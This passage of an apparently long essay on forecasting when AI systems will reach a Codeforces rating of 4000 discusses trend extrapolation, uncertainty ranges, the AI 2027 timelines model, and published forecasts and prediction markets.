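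on a benchmark of difficulty $D_b$, where $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the Elo formula with different units, except that each benchmark has its own slope. Because the benchmarks overlap, a computer can put all the models on one scale, even if two of them never took the same test.

Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score on the index has risen in a fairly straight line, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 6 points a year among models without long reasoning.

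Converting index points to Codeforces ratings is the weak step. GPT-4o has 128.8 points on the current index and a Codeforces rating of 808, while o3 has 147.1 points and a rating of 2724. One index point therefore corresponds to about 105 rating points. At 14 index points a year, ratings would rise by 122 points a month and reach 4000 in November 2025, almost as early as under Vinding's assumptions. The same conversion gives GPT-5.4 a rating of about 3710, over 500 points more than DeepSeek measured.

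Models also differ in what they are good at. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index, but its Codeforces rating is 154 points higher in DeepSeek's own tests. An index is therefore more useful for checking whether general AI progress has slowed than for predicting when models will reach a particular rating.

### Chess engines as a reference class

A forecaster can also look at how ratings rose in a similar field, most obviously chess, which has used Elo ratings for decades and in which computers passed the best humans long ago. Our World in Data (2024) gives the highest engine rating for each year from 1985, based mostly on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has programs play thousands of games against each other. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, that list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631. Engines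 now exceed 3600, though on other rating lists.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the Swedish ratings as a linear trend and looks for sudden jumps. It finds no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress, and only one equal to four years, in 2008. This is good evidence that ratings can keep rising steadily for decades, well past the human level.

Chess is poor evidence about how fast AI ratings on Codeforces will rise. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks counts an improvement of 950 points between 2006 and the latest version of the chess engine Stockfish, or about 53 points a year. At that rate, closing the gap from o3 to 4000 would take 24 years. AI ratings on Codeforces have risen about nine times as fast, so although chess supports a linear extrapolation, forecasters should not use its slope.

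Replying to Banks, Dann Corbit argued that adding 1,000 points to a very strong engine is far harder than adding them to a weak one. He may be right about the effort, since equal steps in rating mean equal changes in the odds of winning but can take different amounts of work. Ever faster computers and better methods allowed chess ratings to rise steadily. An AI trend that depends on spending more each year could slow when the money runs out.

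The slope also depends on the opponents. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, Larry Kaufman reported that rating gaps between ordinary chess engines shrank by about a third when he measured them against Lc0, a neural-network engine. The ordinary engines had partly become better at beating programs like themselves. AI systems on Codeforces are instead rated against humans, so the slope can't be measured once a system always beats them.

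### Errors in past extrapolations

Researchers can back-test a method to find out how accurate it is, by fitting it to older data and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date and fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth.

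Each method used either the release date or the training compute as its input. Some predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. Others used a straight line to predict one of two general measures, then converted the result into a benchmark score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best explains the differences between models. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

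| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using a general measure as an intermediate step improved forecasts that started from the release date. If a model solves half of a set of equally difficult contest problems, an error of 9.5 percentage points corresponds to about 66 rating points, or a month and a half of progress at 42 points a month.

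That would be an excellent result for a forecast 30 months ahead, but the back-test does not cover periods that long. Some of its test windows lasted only two months, and each contained few leading models. Most of the models also predated long reasoning, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the shift to long reasoning could make their forecasts too cautious.

Predictions within one training run are more accurate, but their accuracy still depends on the forecasting method, even though the developer, data and architecture stay the same. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), an S-curve fitted to the logarithm of the number of training steps had an error of 2 percentage points on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while a method based on the model's training loss overshot by 8 points.

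Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to long-run trends in four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with one line for models without long reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for models with it. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no external tools, a single straight line did best.

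Contest programming resembles the three measures on which progress sped up, because computers can check the answers and developers train for it directly. A straight line is therefore a reasonable model between changes in method, but a single line is unlikely to fit the whole record.

### Choosing the fitting window

The choice of period used to estimate the rate can change the forecast date by years. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the AI succeeds at it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 on. A tenfold increase would take about 21 months at the whole-record rate and 14 months at the rate since 2023.

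A good rule is to use a fitting window at least as long as the period to be forecast. If the difference between two ratings has a standard error of 140 points, and a forecaster uses it to extend a trend of *T* months by another *H* months, the error in the rate alone adds

$$140 \times \frac{H}{T}$$

points to the error of the projected rating. The 35 months from AlphaCode to o3 and a 30-month forecast give about 120 points. The 3.3 months from o1-ioi to o3 and a 10-month forecast give over 400. The record rose by about 280 points a month in that short window, which would have put a rating of 4000 in May 2025.

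The window should include only models that held the record, since weaker releases don't show what was possible at the time, and only results from one version of the test. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 20% larger in the new version, so joining the two series would have made progress look faster. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven systems, but adding a constant to the old results would probably not have made them comparable. Codeforces ratings should likewise be compared at the same number of attempts and similar test-time compute whenever possible.

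A fitted line can also pass far from the latest record. A least-squares line through AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2, o1-ioi and o3 rises by 33 points a month, but it passes about 460 points below o3 and reaches 4000 in May 2029. A line with the same slope that starts from o3 reaches 4000 in March 2028. Because AI systems do not lose abilities they have already shown, the forecast should start from the latest rating unless there is reason to think it was a fluke.

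When a new method has just appeared, the long window may be out of date and the short one too noisy, so it is better to use both rates. Our forecaster might assume that reasoning models would gain 133 points a month for six months and 42 a month after that. The first six months would add 800 points and the remaining 476 would take about 11 months, which gives a central date in late May 2026. The forecaster has to judge how long the fast period will last, but this method makes that assumption explicit.

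### Noticing a change of regime

A change in the rate is more credible if it has a known cause. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, argues that the recent fast pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget very quickly, but once that budget is a large share of the total, it can only grow about as fast as the total. Forecasters can therefore track this share as well as the ratings.

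A bend in a fitted curve does not justify forecasting a slowdown without an identifiable cause. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so the comparison favours the S-curve. They acknowledge this and present the result as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are.

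Ge and colleagues also show how progress could look exponential for years if it came from a series of technologies, each following an S-curve and each taking off as the previous one levelled off. The trend would then continue only while new breakthroughs kept arriving. This is plausible, but the predicted slowdown has not appeared in Epoch AI's index, where the record rose by 15 points from June 2025 to June 2026.

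Statistical tests can detect a change quickly, but they also raise many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On real data, it detected a near doubling in the pace of progress from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the same month for its index but October 2024 for METR's time horizons, so a break found this way can easily be off by half a year.

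Codeforces ratings appear much less often than the scores in those indices, so a forecaster needs a simpler check. Epoch AI publishes a range in which the next record-setting model should fall with 90% probability, for example 165 to 175 index points in early December 2026. A forecaster can put a similar range around a rating trend and compare each new record with it. A single record outside the range is a reason to check how the developer tested the model. If the range is right, two records in a row would fall outside it on the same side only about once in 200 times, so that result is a reason to fit a new line.

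A record that stays flat for some months is weak evidence that progress has slowed. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023, and progress afterwards was faster than before. The Codeforces record barely moved between February and September 2026, but few developers published ratings in that time.

The two records since o3 do not justify abandoning the slower line. Gemini 3 Deep Think was about 150 points above it and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 120 points below, and differences in testing could explain either gap. The line from o3 still reaches 4000 in July 2027. A line rising at the same rate from DeepSeek's 3471 reaches it in late September 2027. The strongest unpublished systems are probably ahead of both lines, so a forecaster who expects one of their developers to publish a rating soon should choose an earlier date.

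## Setting the width of the forecast

In early 2025, a forecaster could have projected that an AI would reach a rating of 4000 in October 2025 or in July 2027, depending on whether she expected ratings to rise by 133 or 42 points a month. To turn these dates into a percentile forecast, she would also have needed to judge how likely each growth rate was and allow for everything else that could change the date.

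### What can move the date

| Source of uncertainty | How it enters the calculation |
|---|---|
| Error in the current rating | Makes the gap to 4000 larger or smaller |
| Unknown future growth rate | Divides the gap, so it stretches or shrinks the whole wait |
| Sudden jump | Takes several hundred points off the gap at once |
| Stall | Adds the length of the pause, or makes the date "never" |
| Ambiguous wording | Requires a forecast for each reading, weighted by how likely a judge is to adopt it |
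| Event never recorded | Adds a delay before publication, or makes the date "never" |

The average gain of 42 points a month from AlphaCode to o3 already includes the jump of late 2024. A forecaster who uses this average as her ordinary rate and adds a separate chance of another such jump should lower that rate to avoid counting a jump twice.

When a question's wording is ambiguous, a forecaster should average her probabilities across the possible readings, not her dates. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that an AI system will reach the rating by the end of 2027 on a loose reading and 20% on a strict one, and thinks a judge is 70% likely to choose the loose reading. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. She can't average the dates because one of them may be "never".

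Rating error affects the date a system is reported to reach the target, as well as the estimate of the starting rating. If the question asks about the first published rating of 4000, a developer could reach it by luck. If five developers each test a system with a true rating of 3900, and each test has a standard error of 120 points, the chance that at least one reports 4000 or more is about 68%. The first published rating of 4000 could therefore come somewhat before any system's true rating is that high.

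### From growth rates to dates

The forecaster starts with the growth rate. Her central value is 42 points a month, the average since AlphaCode, and her fast value is Magnus Vinding's 133. For the slow value she chooses 13, which is about a third of 42, just as 42 is about a third of 133. It is also a little below the 18 points a month seen in the years before reasoning models. She puts a 10% chance on growth slower than 13 and a 10% chance on growth faster than 133.

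A log-normal distribution fits these three numbers well. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, so that doubling is as likely as halving. This suits a growth rate that could be several times higher or lower than expected but can't be negative. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(133/13)}{2 \times 1.2816} \approx 0.91$$

because the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 1.2816 standard deviations from the middle.

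To simulate the arrival time, a computer draws 10,000 growth rates from this distribution, divides the gap of 1,276 points by each, and sorts the results. The 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th shortest times give the dates by which the chance of arrival is 10%, 50% and 90%. Because the growth rate is the only uncertain input, the forecaster can check the answer by hand.

| Points a month | Chance of growing at least this fast | Months to gain 1,276 points | Date |
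|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 10% | 9.6 | October 2025 |
| 42 | 50% | 30.4 | July 2027 |
| 13 | 90% | 98.2 | February 2033 |

The forecast is therefore 10 months, two and a half years and about eight years, counted from o3's announcement in December 2024.

The late side of the forecast is much longer than the early side because the wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate. If the expected wait is 30 months, growth three times as fast as expected shortens it by 20 months, while growth a third as fast lengthens it by 60. This skew puts the most likely month in January 2026, the median in July 2027 and the average in October 2028.

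Including a standard error of 100 points for o3's rating moves the 90% date by less than a month, because independent errors combine through their squares and the error in the growth rate is far larger.

The simulation also assumes that each of the 10,000 runs keeps the same growth rate until the end. A run that starts at 13 points a month grows at that rate for eight years. If the simulation drew a new rate every year instead, slow years would usually be followed by faster ones, and the median would fall to just over two years and the 90% date to about four.

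Ratings rose slowly for more than two and a half years after AlphaCode, then abruptly began to rise faster, so the record supports neither extreme. A forecaster who expects slow periods to end within a few years should bring the 90% date forward, and one who fears a lasting slowdown should leave it near eight years.

### A stall or a missing record

None of the runs so far fails to reach 4000, because every growth rate is above zero. A permanent stall has to be added separately. Suppose the forecaster gives it a 5% chance. Out of 10,000 runs, 500 now never arrive. The 9,000th arrival is therefore the 9,000th out of 9,500, which is the 94.7th percentile of the runs that do arrive. In general, with a stall probability *s*, the chance of arrival within *t* months is

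$$P(T \le t) = (1 - s)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/30.4)}{0.91}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The table shows the results for several values of *s*.

| Chance of a permanent stall | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 months | 8 years |
| 2% | 31 months | 9 years |
| 5% | 32 months | 11 years |
| 8% | 34 months | 16 years |
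| 10% | 34 months | never |

A 5% chance of a stall adds two months to the median and almost three years to the 90% date. Few runs arrive that late, so the 90% date has to move much later to make up for the runs that stall. With a 10% chance of a stall, too few runs arrive for the forecast to ever reach 90%.

The forecaster has to choose the stall probability by judgement, because past ratings barely constrain it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that fitting an S-shaped curve does not reliably show where progress will stop. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. The forecaster can instead list things that could stop progress for good, such as a lasting ban on stronger systems or the end of investment in them, and add up their rough probabilities.

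A permanent stall also becomes more likely as time passes without news. After two years without any, about 62% of the original probability would be left, so the chance of a stall would rise from 5% to 8%. If the 11-year date passed, it would be one half. News of higher ratings would lower it.

The chance that nobody ever records the event affects the forecast in the same way. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that developers and independent testers all stop publishing ratings before an AI reaches 4000. Combined with the 5% chance of a stall, this makes the probability that the event is ever recorded 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The median becomes 37 months and the 90% date becomes "never", although she is still quite confident about the technology. Multiplying the two probabilities treats the risks as independent. But developers are more likely to stop publishing ratings if progress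 stalls, so the true chance of "never" may be slightly lower.

A temporary pause is simpler, since it delays later arrivals by its own length. If a chip shortage froze ratings for two years, AI systems would reach each higher rating two years later. The slow growth rates already cover part of this risk, so the forecaster should add a pause only if she has a particular cause in mind.

### Which input matters most

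A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and shows how much the result changes. The baseline here is the forecast with a 5% stall, and the last column is rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Change to one input | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 months | 11 years |
| o3's true rating was 130 points higher | 29 months | 10 years |
| o3's true rating was 130 points lower | 36 months | 12 years |
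| Central growth rate of 84 points a month | 16 months | 5.5 years |
| Central growth rate of 21 points a month | 65 months | 22 years |
| Growth rates of 23, 42 and 75 instead of 13, 42 and 133 | 31 months | 5.5 years |
| A jump of 400 points in the first few months | 22 months | 7.5 years |
| No chance of a stall | 30 months | 8 years |
| 10% chance of a stall | 34 months | never |
| Three-month delay before publication | 35 months | 11.5 years |

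The median depends most on the central growth rate. The 90% date depends heavily on the spread of growth rates and the probability of a stall, which have little effect on the median. Someone who needs only the median needn't spend long on the stall probability, but someone who wants to know how late the event might be should spend more time on it than on o3's exact rating.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend, which has been a straight line in every run so far. If growth starts at 42 points a month, the gap closes in 18 months if each further 100 points takes 10% less time than the last, and in 57 months if each takes 10% more. Both assumptions are plausible, and over a single year either would be hard to tell apart from a straight line.

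Changing inputs one at a time can hide how they interact. A jump of 400 points saves three months if ratings are rising by 133 a month, and 31 months if they are rising by 13. Jumps therefore matter most in the slow runs, and a likely jump shortens the late tail by more than it moves the median.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 uses a larger simulation of this kind to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, 30 times as fast. The AI must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

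The simpler of the team's two models extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from March 2025, when the best public AI model succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task. That is 80,000 times as long, or about 16 doublings, which would take 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

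Lifland was very unsure of these inputs. His 10%-to-90% range for the required horizon was one month to 1,200 years, which would move the 73-month estimate to between 42 and 104 months. His range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which gives 41 to 147 months. The simulation then added time for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It also subtracted time because AI would speed up research and because companies would have better models than the ones they had released.

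Lifland was also uncertain about the shape of the trend, and gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the 16 doublings take 37 months instead of 73.

With so many uncertain inputs, the ranges came out decades wide.

| Lifland's forecast | Median | 10% to 90% range |
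|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Second model, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Second model, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The second model estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. One gap was an allowance for unknown unknowns, with a median of 5.5 months and a range from 1 to 30. The simulation correlated the sizes of the other gaps, so a run with one large gap tended to have several. This widens the spread of the total, because long and short gaps offset each other less often.

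These distributions are skewed toward later dates, like the Codeforces one. In the May version of the time-horizon model, the most likely single year was 2027, two years before the median. Someone who hears that 2027 is the most likely year may wrongly conclude that the event will probably have happened by then.

AI 2027 also listed how much each change in May moved the median. Better modelling of diminishing returns in research added 13 months to the time-horizon model, and a new treatment of accelerating growth added five. New estimates of growth in computing power and research staff made no difference. The effects of all the changes add up to 21 months, but the median moved by 18. AI 2027 attributes the difference to random error, since each figure came from only 5,000 runs.

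In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of the model's structure. The AI 2027 team answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Many of the objections were to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only

$$\frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

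The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal also argued that the model fitted past data poorly when run backwards, and that many different curves fit the same data but give very different forecasts.

The team replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, which would delay the date when the horizon becomes infinite. It also argued that if an AI ever becomes better than humans at tasks of every length, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential, because such an AI has an infinite time horizon by definition. That argument is sound, but it leaves open whether the acceleration starts at tasks of one hour or one year, and the forecast depends on that. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months.

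The team accepted several of titotal's points, including a bug in the simulation's multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway through, it should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing the bug made the median nine months later. All the corrections together, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

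The corrected median was still well inside the original range. This is a good argument for wide intervals, because a simulation never includes the chance that its own code is wrong. But the wide range didn't help anyone who had relied on the 55%. A forecaster who has just built a complicated model should therefore both widen the range and move her probabilities partway towards those of simpler methods.

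The width also depends on the conditions the forecast assumes. Lifland and his colleagues assumed no major catastrophe, no government or voluntary slowdown, and no serious supply chain disruption. Their overall forecasts allowed for influences outside the models, and Lifland's April median moved to 2030. The Codeforces simulation has fewer stated conditions because it includes a lasting ban among the causes of a stall.

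By November 2026, commentators disagreed about whether AI progress was ahead of or behind the AI 2027 scenario. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discussed a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and placed this several months ahead of the scenario. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real research tasks AI could complete was growing far more slowly than the scenario implied. They used different measures, so both could be right. More data will not narrow the forecast much until people agree on which measure to use.

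### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a much narrower forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra, a researcher who soon afterwards wrote that she worked at METR, predicted the longest 50%-success time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5.

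Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts "already feel much too conservative". She now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

Twelve hours was still below her 20th percentile, so the record had not exceeded her range. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, which put the record far ahead of the pace her range implied. To go from 4.8 hours to 24 by the end of December, the record had to double about every 5.7 months, which would have taken it to 12 hours in July. Even on the path to 40 hours, it would not have reached 12 until May.

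Her range left little room for faster growth. Her 80th percentile, 40 hours, required a doubling time of about 4.3 months. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published almost exactly that figure as the average since 2023, so the result would reach her 80th percentile if growth continued at its recent rate. She had considered the faster trend, but raised her median only from a little under 20 hours to 24 because she wasn't sure it would last.

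Cotra's 20th-to-80th-percentile range, 15 to 40 hours, was also narrow for such a noisy measure. In METR's original task set, the upper bound for Opus 4.5, which held the record in January, was about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the central estimate. That model might therefore already have been close to her median for December. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If that uncertainty is log-normal, the middle 60% spans a factor of about three. Cotra's range spanned a factor of 2.7, although it also had to cover a year of unknown progress.

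A 100-point error in the starting point hardly affects the Codeforces forecast, because the gap is 1,276 points. For task lengths, the error was about as large as a year's expected progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones. It was therefore unclear whether progress had sped up. Cotra knew about the noise, but had another reason to revise her forecast. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours.

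In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The record was then about 16 hours, just inside the lower end of Cotra's range. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the figure required only 50% success and covered only software tasks, and that models still had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% success. A forecast about 80% success would have stayed measurable for longer.

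In November, METR changed its measure to a new set of tasks, which includes more open-ended tasks and ones that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Cotra had warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately. A figure from the new tasks is not strictly comparable with the old ones, so it can't clearly show whether her January range or her revised guess was closer.

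Her January range was too narrow for what she knew at the time. Even if the final figure falls inside it, one such result can't show that it was wide enough. The revision was also weak because it moved the central guess more than fourfold, largely on the basis of one very noisy record. It would have been safer in February to keep 24 hours well inside the range and raise the upper end to 100 hours or more.

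Cotra gave a much wider range for AI revenue than for time horizons. She had predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. For December 2026 her median was $110 billion, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. The top of that range is five times the bottom, compared with 2.7 times for time horizons. Past errors are a good guide to how wide a range should be, and the wider range seems sensible given that her previous revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8.

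In another case, the result did fall outside a narrow forecast range. thezvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, so even the low end of that range matched the top of Greenblatt's.

### Justified width and evasion

Making every range enormous would avoid such mistakes, but the forecasts would be less useful. A forecast that an AI will reach 4000 "between 2025 and 2060" is probably right, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to prepare for 2026. A wide percentile forecast is more useful because it also gives probabilities for the near future. The early-2025 forecast gave a 10% chance of a rating of 4000 within ten months, which is enough to matter to someone who would be harmed by being unprepared.

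titotal doubted that numbers help when so little is known, and recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". The AI 2027 team agreed about robust plans but replied that the phrase is hard to apply without numbers. It could mean an equal chance in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to company executives who expect powerful AI soon. Someone deciding whether to go to law school would act differently in the two cases. A person who puts a 10% chance on being overtaken by AI before graduating may still decide to go, and can explain why.

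The team is right that refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the decision. But titotal's worry is also partly justified, because a simulation with a dozen inputs looks more scientific than the guesses it is based on. The best protection against this is to publish the guesses, as Lifland and his colleagues did, so that readers can change them.

A forecaster who wants a wide range should also describe what happens at each end. In the early-2025 forecast, the dates before October 2025 cover the case where reasoning models keep gaining about 400 points every three months. The dates after 2033 cover the case where the jump to o3 was a one-off success and ratings go back to rising by 13 points a month or less. "Never" covers a lasting ban, an end to investment, or a loss of interest in publishing ratings. If she can't describe a plausible way for an AI to take until 2033, she should bring the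 90% date forward.

She should then say what evidence would rule these scenarios out, and how soon. The difference between two reported ratings has a standard error of about 140 points, so a difference of 280 would be fairly convincing. If ratings grew by 133 points a month, they would be 280 points above the path for 42 points a month after about three months. If they grew by 13 points a month, they would be 280 points below that path after about ten months. She could expect to know which scenario was closest by the end of 2025, if developers kept publishing ratings.

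AI developers published few ratings in 2025, but Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 in February 2026 settled much of the question of how fast the record was rising. The record had risen by 731 points in 14 months. It would have risen by about 180 points in the slow scenario, at 13 points a month, and by more than 1,800 in the fast scenario, at 133 points a month. Neither scenario had happened, though growth could still change later.

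The forecast range narrows as ratings rise, even if the forecaster learns nothing about future growth, because its width in months is proportional to the remaining gap. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rating of 3471 in September 2026 leaves a gap of 529 points to 4000. At the original growth rates of 133, 42 and 13 points per month, the forecast dates are January 2027, September 2027 and January 2030. The 10% and 90% dates are three years apart instead of more than seven.

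She could also halve the spread of growth rates, because both extremes missed. The dates would then be April 2027, September 2027 and August 2028. That forecast would probably be overconfident, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the nearly flat record between February and September 2026 reflects a real slowdown. The wider range is safer, but it still assumes that someone will publish the rating. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody ever will, her median moves to November 2027 and her 90% date becomes "never".

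## Published forecasts and how they scored

Around March 2025, Simon Skade, who has a background in AI alignment research, forecast when AI would reach a rating of 4000. He posted the forecast in *Towards Keeperhood's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as Towards Keeperhood. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentile arrival times were 9 months, 2.5 years and 11.5 years, or about December 2025, September 2027 and September 2036.

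These numbers are close to the simulation's 10 months, two and a half years, and eight to eleven years, counted from December 2024. Skade used no such model. He said he hadn't thought carefully about his predictions and summed them up as "I don't know".

His forecast applied only if no policy stopped nearly all AI progress and no huge global catastrophe happened first. Neither has happened, so the forecast still applies, but he didn't define what counts as reaching a rating of 4000.

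In the same post, he forecast when the world's best mathematicians would consider an AI better at mathematical research than the best human mathematician. His dates were 2, 7.5 and 28 years away. He also gave 3, 12 and 37 years for when the sun would start to "get eaten", meaning used by an AI as raw material.

### Prediction markets

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Manifold's market *Top score on codeforces by an AI model at the end of 2025* divided the possible ratings into seven brackets. Traders put 66% on a rating of 4000 or more on 4 April 2025, and 72% eight days later. They put only 1% on the lowest bracket, below 2750, which would win if nobody improved on o3.

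In a second market, Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, traders bet on whether an AI would pass 3985, the highest human rating at the end of 2024. For a yes, an AI laboratory had to announce and verify the result by 31 December 2025. The table gives the market's probability on four dates and the Brier score for each, assuming that the answer was no. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gets 0.25.

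| Date in 2025 | Probability of passing 3985 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 69% | 0.48 |
| 31 January | 42% | 0.18 |
| 12 April | 68% | 0.46 |
| 12 July | 25% | 0.06 |

The January figures are weak evidence because only three people had traded by the 10th and six by the 31st, when the Manifold price was 42%. By 12 July, 25 people had traded and the price had fallen to 25%.

No developer is known to have published a rating above o3's by the end of 2025. Under the markets' criteria, the first should therefore have resolved to its lowest bracket and the second to no. The scores here are based on the published record and would change if Manifold had accepted other evidence, such as OpenAI's perfect score at the ICPC finals.

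A 70% forecast should fail three times in ten, so one failure is unremarkable. Giving the lowest bracket only 1% was a much worse miss. Traders seem to have thought hard about how fast AI would improve but too little about whether anyone would publish a rating.

Traders in a third market bet on whether an AI would be the top competitive coder on Codeforces by the end of 2025. Accrue's *Mr Beastly*, a list of one Manifold user's markets, shows it as resolved, with 47 traders and a probability of 4%. The list doesn't give the outcome, but the low probability suggests it was no.

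Wording can also make a market's percentages hard to interpret. Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* is a question about what share of Codeforces users will be rated below the best AI agent at the end of each year. The agent must submit its own solutions to the site and use at most $80 of resources per contest. Traders put the answer at 45% for 2025, 59% for 2026 and 68% for 2027.

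These figures look low, given that OpenAI had placed o1 above 89% of contestants in 2024. They may reflect doubt that a qualifying agent would be found, since the market's creator announced in June 2025 that a year would resolve to 0% without one. If traders were sure that a qualifying agent would beat 95% of people, a price of 45% would imply a 47% chance that such an agent existed.

A question about contest performance is easier to settle. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* required an AI to do well enough for a gold medal before 2026, under conditions substantially equivalent to those of the human contestants. It did not limit computing power or require an official entry. The market resolved to yes.

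### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines its users' predictions without betting. For the question *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), 489 forecasters gave a combined probability of about 1%. The answer was no, but GrandCode came first in three rounds less than fifteen months after the question closed.

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) is a longer-running question about coding problems that counts only first attempts. It opened in June 2021 and closes in 2081 unless it resolves sooner. Forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, which the site summarises by its quartiles, the dates by which the event is 25%, 50% and 75% likely.

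| Seen in | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 18 March 2027 | 3 February 2030 |
| July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 7 November 2029 |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 February 2030 |

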